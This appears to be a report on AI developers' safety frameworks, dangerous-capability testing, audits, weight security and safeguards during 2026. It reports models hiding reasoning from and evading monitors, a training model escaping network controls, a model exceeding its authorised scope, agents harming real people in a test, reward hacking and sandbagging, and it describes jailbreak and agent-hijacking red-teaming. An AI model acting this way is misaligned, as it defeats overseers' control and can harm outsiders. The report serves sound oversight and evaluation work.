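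Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer when a user opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control. These published examples involve one browser and one operating system, whereas the threshold refers to "many" systems. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious interpretation.

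The framework allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI considered whether a criminal could cause such harm by misusing Astra, and whether Astra could cause it by taking actions that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI tried to limit misuse by training Astra to refuse forbidden requests more reliably. In tests that used known ways around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters would have to catch the other 8.5%. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems.

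OpenAI relied on training and monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its programming tool, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors can stop a customer's task, and OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first statement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could control its written chain of thought better than the earlier model could, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the monitors. Monitoring, one of the safeguards that justified the release, was therefore less reliable for Astra than for the earlier model. OpenAI responded that Astra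 broke safety restrictions less often overall, and that it evaded the monitors mainly when testers asked it to.

That answer depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests. UK AISI's less reassuring simulation results became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and a threshold that is harder to test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company judged that the model had reached the first of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the second, which concerns novel weapons. METR's *Featured Research* lists an evaluation of the model, conducted in partnership with Anthropic, under the same date.

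OpenAI and Anthropic had very different kinds of evidence. OpenAI's testers could watch Astra break into a browser, which is close to what the Critical threshold describes. Asking people to make a new pathogen as a test would be irresponsible, so Anthropic has to infer whether a model would help them from safer tasks, such as written questions and laboratory exercises with harmless organisms. It then has to judge how much further a real attacker would get.

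Anthropic had faced the same problem in June with Claude Mythos 5. That case showed that a model can seriously help skilled people and still fall below the second threshold, so the decision depends on how much help is too much and how new a weapon has to be to count.

A company that waits for convincing evidence that a model could help create a novel weapon may apply stronger safeguards too late, but one that assumes any doubt means the threshold has been crossed may needlessly withhold a useful model from medical researchers. OpenAI reduced this problem with Astra by strengthening its protections as soon as it could no longer rule out the Critical level, then gathering more evidence before making a final decision.

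### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy required safeguards at each capability threshold, and the company promised to pause development if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that promise. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead publishes a roadmap of the safety measures it hopes to achieve and regular reports on the risks of its models.

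Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence over how the technology developed. This argument is reasonable for one company, but every leading developer can make it, and none of them will stop if they all do.

Anthropic has also withdrawn the promise for the situation where it mattered most, a close race. Companies in a close race have the strongest reason to neglect safety, whereas a company far ahead of its rivals can pause without losing much. The cluster of flagship releases in November 2026 suggests that Anthropic would seldom have the significant lead that a pause now requires.

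Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work later in the year, so the news site Transformer was premature in calling the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

### The pauses of 2026

| What stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | To strengthen its research environments after the Hugging Face attack |
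| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To set higher safety and security standards and gather more evidence |
| OpenAI: internal work on Astra without the stricter controls | From 7 August, until each task met them | Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days in September and October | A model in training had got past the network controls |
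| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic: pre-training of new advanced models | Six weeks | Unrelated to any security incident, according to the company |

Of OpenAI's pauses, only the restrictions on Astra's internal work followed directly from a capability threshold. Most of the others came after something had gone wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack.

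The September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when a model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to gain limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, and that OpenAI's Control Room system can now stop a research task from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, such as attack a network. The reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its conduct, since it did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI still withheld the model, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead.

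OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes rules that respond to this kind of problem. Models now train without live internet access, and each must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI also wants a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model has reached a threshold. The company admits that its safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

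OpenAI said that its pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stresses that the company's "pacing" in August was a targeted slowdown, not a freeze on development.

The pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes give up time and money for safety, even without a clear duty to. They are weaker evidence that frameworks bind companies, because a company that pauses when its written policy doesn't require it can also decide when to resume. The framework probably mattered most on 7 August. OpenAI had defined the Critical level long before, so its staff could compare Astra with that definition, and it would have been awkward to pretend the results were ordinary.

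California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He blamed a company culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested these allegations.

### Vague promises and outside checks

A company may follow its framework exactly and still have promised very little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praises the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In the case of Astra, two experts could agree on all of OpenAI's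 test results and still disagree about whether the safeguards had "sufficiently" reduced the risk.

Companies can reply that nobody yet knows what the right standard is. A numerical limit that looked strict in 2023 might be pointless by 2026, and a rigid rule could force a company to focus on the wrong danger. This is a good reason to allow changes, but not to let the company alone decide whether it has met its own standard.

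Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders can't fill this gap by reading what companies publish, because many important details are confidential and need expert interpretation. They want independent auditors to see the internal evidence, check the company's claims and report on them. They propose four levels of assurance. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the best of current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception at the highest level, but nobody yet knows how to reach it.

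Some outside checks already exist. METR has reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that a document review alone might have missed.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to judge whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect what readers can conclude.

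thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September, which was access equal to an employee's. The assessors receive what OpenAI considers each evaluation to need. They can report that a safeguard is weak, but the decision to release a model remains with the company.

### How independent raters score the frameworks

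In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept.

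The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for the same month looked at companies' conduct as well as their policies. Eight experts graded the companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

Both sets of scores came out before Anthropic dropped its promise and before OpenAI's pauses. They also depend on the raters' choice of criteria. When raters score documents, a company gets credit for writing down a strict rule, whether or not it would follow the rule, and none for an unplanned pause like the one OpenAI made in September. A low score is still informative, because an outsider can't hold a company to a limit it never stated.

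### Common limits for all developers

OpenAI now argues that companies shouldn't each decide alone. In a post published around 1 December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Each developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed the next limit. Common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind careless ones, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise.

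OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that developers' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but nobody outside the company can verify them.

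The company wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor a model's behaviour, which had become harder with Astra. Its proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

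## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold has no effect until someone tests whether a model has reached it. Testers use four main methods: question sets, realistic tasks for agents, trials that compare people's performance with and without the model, and red-teaming. The methods differ in cost and in how closely they resemble a real attack.

### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest tests. The tester gives the model a long list of written questions and compares its score with experts' scores. By December 2025, leading models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that it can carry out a plan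 or that a person could act on its advice. A low score is useful for screening, because a model that gets basic virology wrong is unlikely to help much with making a virus, so the developer can probably skip the more expensive tests.

Agent tasks test whether a model can reach a goal using the tools it is given. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. The model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. Zero Energy has stronger security than the weakly defended network that Claude Mythos Preview took over in April, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

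Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed on the range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Agent tasks like this one show that a model can plan, recover from mistakes and link many steps, which question sets can't show. They don't show how much the model would help a human attacker, which UK AISI did not measure.

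Trials that compare people with and without access to a model measure uplift directly. One of these, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, found no clear benefit to beginners. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a smaller trial that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. With groups this small, one unusually able participant can change the result, and writing a good plan does not show that a person could carry it out.

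In red-teaming, experts try to make a model or its safeguards fail. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US testing body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws and at first thought attackers could not use them, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites.

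A test that finds no flaw does not prove there is none, because other testers, or the same ones with more time, might still find one. UK AISI therefore also reports how long its attacks take. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets around a model's safety rules in general) rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. But they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

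### From a test result to a decision

A model probably lacks a dangerous ability if it fails tests after a serious effort to draw that ability out. The effort has to include removing the model's refusals, giving it good tools and enough computing power, and letting it try many times. If the model succeeds, the developer has good reason to add protections, but the result does not prove that the model would cause harm in the world.

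The simulated network Zero Energy illustrates how test conditions can differ from real ones. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to notice an intruder. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

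The models could also have performed better with improved software, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes UK AISI as saying that its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling".

### What repeated failure shows

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that is still consistent with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

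**p = 1 − 0.05¹ᐟⁿ**

For ten failures, 0.05¹ᐟ¹⁰ is about 0.74, so p is about 26%. A model that would succeed roughly one time in four could therefore fail all ten attempts by chance. For 100 failures, p is about 3%. When the number of attempts, n, is large, p is approximately 3/n.

The last column of the table shows what an attacker could do with 100 attempts at the highest rate consistent with the test results.

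| Attempts in the test, all failures | Highest success rate still consistent with them | Chance of at least one success in 100 real attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

A low success rate may therefore be little comfort if attempts are cheap and failure has no further consequences for the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. At that price per attempt, a model with a 3% success rate would cost about $5,600 per success. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that testers consider reporting this expected cost alongside the success rate. The success rate matters more for a biological weapon, where each attempt takes materials and months of work.

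A few successes in a small number of attempts also leave a model's true success rate uncertain. Mythos Preview took over the earlier network in three of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%.

The formula accounts only for failures due to chance. If the testing software cuts the model off before it can finish, the model may fail 100 times for that same reason, and the 99 failures after the first provide almost no further evidence.

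### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. In one set of UK AISI cyber tests, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the higher limit. The software around the model also affects results. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber tests when this software condensed earlier work and kept the important parts as the task grew longer, so testing without that feature would have underestimated the model.

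Elicitation for an open-weight model has to go further, because anyone can retrain it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might and tested whether the fine-tuned version crossed OpenAI's capability thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations.

Scores can also be too high because some models find a shortcut that earns the points without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about six hours.

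### Benchmarks that fill up

When the best models score close to 100% on a test, it can no longer rank them or measure how far their abilities exceed it. Developers then need a harder test, which takes time to write. The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time UK AISI used it. The pass rate doesn't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, but cost and time still do. GPT-6 Astra's median was $429 per success and 42.6 hours.

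Test questions also leak. If the answers appear in a model's training data, or the model can look them up during the test, it may score well without having the capability being tested. OpenAI therefore recommends private or newly written tasks. But outsiders can't check private tasks for errors, and faulty tasks are common. Some have a wrong official answer, and others are impossible because a file is missing.

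### Models that recognise a test, and reasoning that is harder to read

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. One that does might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it might deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators have seen signs of this awareness in models' written reasoning, including when the model did not underperform. These signs make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, though they don't prove that the model would act differently outside the test.

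Evaluators often read a model's chain of thought to look for cheating or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to these records since GPT-5. This check is becoming less dependable because newer models may write down less of their relevant reasoning or have more control over what they write. Evaluators can examine the model's internal activity instead, but methods for interpreting it are still immature.

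Even an honest result may not carry over to other situations. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to learn much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, adds that results vary more when evaluators test a system instead of a single model, and more still when they test many agents working together. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic raised a related problem in a November paper. A test that asks one question and counts refusals will miss a model that refuses at first but gives in later in the conversation.

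### Tests that harm outsiders

Realistic tests can be dangerous. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents took sustained action against real people, an incident the institute had reported in August. UK AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

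Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models for cyber abilities, had a similar problem. It meant to isolate its tests from the internet, but OpenAI reports that a configuration mistake let the models get online.

Testers can reduce the risk of such harm to strangers by denying an agent internet access, but the test then gives a poorer idea of what the agent could do for a criminal who gives it full access.

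### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They can test a model while training it and fix faults before release, but a bad result may cost them money.

Outside evaluators bring different methods and have less reason to want a good result, but they usually depend on the developer for access. To review gpt-oss, METR had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and let OpenAI approve the text it published. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit spent only six days at OpenAI over three visits. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, and they described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI,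 but the investigators themselves reported these limits on their work.

Government institutes don't need to sell anything to developers and can consult intelligence agencies. UK AISI and CAISI test models under voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were on the market, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

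### The dispute over Britain's access

That weakness became obvious in September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

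UK AISI had already told a parliamentary committee that it did not have access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to certain American organisations. But the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every leading American model (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that finds unknown flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them. But British testers might find problems that the Americans missed, and a delay would leave less time to fix them before release.

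On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reports that he did not name all of them. British ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about that, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

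### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training and internal use, which a test shortly before release can't cover.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

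Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the widest. Evaluators on the middle level see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those on the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is on the lowest level and is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report.

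OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors are narrower than Altman's promise. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and may speak only to staff OpenAI selects. Apollo can't publish a finding based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi notes that Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of trained models, and plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results in its release decisions.

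An evaluator that might lose a large contract with a developer also has a reason to soften its findings, even if the developer never asks it to. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for it, and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

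### What an auditor must see

The value of an auditor's finding of no serious problem depends on what the auditor could examine. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and specify what the auditor must see at each. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Length | What the auditor must see | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with chains of thought and with safety filters on or off; a summary of safeguards; written statements about training; key staff | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
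| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some internal workings of key systems, with all safeguards removable; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; safety cases; staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full workings of every model; training data; detailed computing records; any process or relevant employee; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or the hardware supply |
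| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; the hardware itself; facilities and staff at short notice | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

After three weeks of API tests, an AAL-1 auditor might conclude that it found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could state that the company had disclosed all its large training runs.

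The higher levels address problems that better tests of one model can't solve. A company has many models at once, including unreleased ones with fewer safeguards and versions customised for particular customers. An auditor may correctly find that the public product is safe and still miss a more dangerous version in the research department. The auditor's finding can also go out of date when the company changes a filter or adds a tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want some checks to run continuously and others to follow each major change.

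Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally, and soon AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million a year at the two highest levels. These sums are small compared with the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs to develop. The larger obstacles are trade secrets, a shortage of qualified auditors, and technology that doesn't exist yet. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. Some contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies followed its recommendations.

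METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1, since its staff can use internal systems. It falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic keeps the design of its models off limits, which that level would not allow. Apollo will see training data and unreleased models at OpenAI, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but only to answer agreed questions about whether models work against their developers. Faculty could not meet AAL-3's payment rule, which requires the money to come from someone other than the company under audit.

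## Protecting model weights and limiting what users can do

Evaluators' judgment that a model is safe to release often depends on protections its developer runs around it, such as filters and account checks. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those protections and train away its refusals. As with an open-weight model, the developer can't monitor the copy or take it back.

The thief also avoids the cost of training. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), running a stolen model takes only chips and the model's architecture, or basic design, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

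### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing an employee or breaking into a data centre with weapons. They defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers each level should probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

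| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks that aren't aimed at the company | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Strict limits on access to weights, software that makes copying difficult, checks for insider threats |
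| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while chips are using them, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

SL2 does not cover theft by employees, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

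The SL4 limit on how fast data can leave works because leading models are very large files. Copying one terabyte takes about two hours at a billion bits a second, but 93 days at a million bits a second, which gives staff time to notice.

However, a model with many customers has to send out a lot of text. A million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, is 32 million bits a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could take the terabyte in less than three days. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought the limits would work well without harming legitimate use, while others thought they would fail and seriously harm it.

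Experts disagreed even more about the highest levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a standard for AI data centres, has since proposed specific requirements for that level.

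Little public evidence shows which security level companies have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate and that no company had published such information. If the estimate is right, most developers could stop an ordinary professional hacker but not reliably stop a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee.

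Developers describe their security measures without claiming to meet a RAND security level. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by April the company thought its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

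Some of these changes resemble RAND's SL3 measures, but a list of improvements can't establish that a developer has reached SL3. An attacker needs only one way in, so strong network security doesn't make up for a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap acknowledges that the company must improve its security quickly and dramatically.

### Copying a model through its answers

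Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. It lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems. The rival still needs a base model and some computing power, whereas someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once.

RAND lists distillation as an attack, but most of the measures in the table do little against it, because the attacker collects the model's answers through the service the company sells. The company can limit the number of questions per account and look for customers who seem to be collecting training data. TechSpot reports that Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 to watch for this. A rival can respond by spreading its questions across many accounts.

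Refusals and filters also limit what distillation can pass on. If a model's answers don't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, a student model can't learn how directly from them. But the student may have no safeguards of its own, and it could learn the missing material elsewhere.

Rivals can also steal the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five-level approach to training methods and other discoveries. These are harder to guard than weights because an employee can reveal an important one in a short conversation, though the recipient would still have to pay for a training run.

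### Layers of safeguards

Companies put several safeguards on a released model because each one fails to catch some misuse. One common safeguard is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels text as allowed or forbidden. It can check the user's request, the model's answer or both.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Openly harmful requests | Requests that get around the training or hide their purpose |
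| Classifiers on requests and answers | Harmful exchanges that the model would have allowed | Subjects they were not built for, and harmful projects split into innocent-looking parts |
| Account checks | Anonymous users, and people with no good reason to use a risky ability | Stolen accounts and dishonest staff at approved organisations |
| Monitoring and bans | Repeated attempts, and patterns across many conversations | An attack that succeeds at once, and banned users who return under another name |

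Suppose refusal training stops 90% of harmful attempts and a classifier stops 90% of the rest. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 100 succeeds, so an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the company bans an account after ten attempts, the attacker's chance falls to about 10% per account, and account checks make each new account harder to get.

In practice, the failures are often not independent. Someone who finds a method that defeats both layers can use it repeatedly, so UK AISI looks for universal jailbreaks.

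The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second system's safeguards took them more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

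This is real progress, and it came after several companies had added layers of protection. But the 40-fold figure compares only two systems, on one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute's experts broke the second system too, as they have every system they have tested. Using universal jailbreaks, they got forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The time measurement doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers to cause harm.

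Protection is much weaker on subjects other than biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, reports that it took five hours of work to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Simple, widely known jailbreaks still work on some recent systems.

More capable models aren't reliably better at resisting attacks. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The strength of a model's safeguards seems to depend mainly on how much work the company puts into them.

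Safeguards also work only when they are switched on. Anthropic introduced classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but it did not run them on contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing the public version of a model would not have revealed this gap.

### One model with two levels of access

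A company can limit the damage from bypassed safeguards by restricting who can use a model's riskiest abilities. In staged access, it starts with a small group of users and adds more as it learns how the model behaves. In tiered access, different customers get different safeguards, perhaps permanently.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with tiered access. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company describing them as one model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2. Fable blocks some high-risk work in cybersecurity and science. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered Mythos only to certain American organisations it had approved for cybersecurity or life-sciences work.

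Checking who users are partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a model can't judge a request from its text alone. A company that has done this can help a hospital's security team find flaws in the hospital's software and refuse the same request from a stranger. Giving defenders the model first also lets them fix some flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

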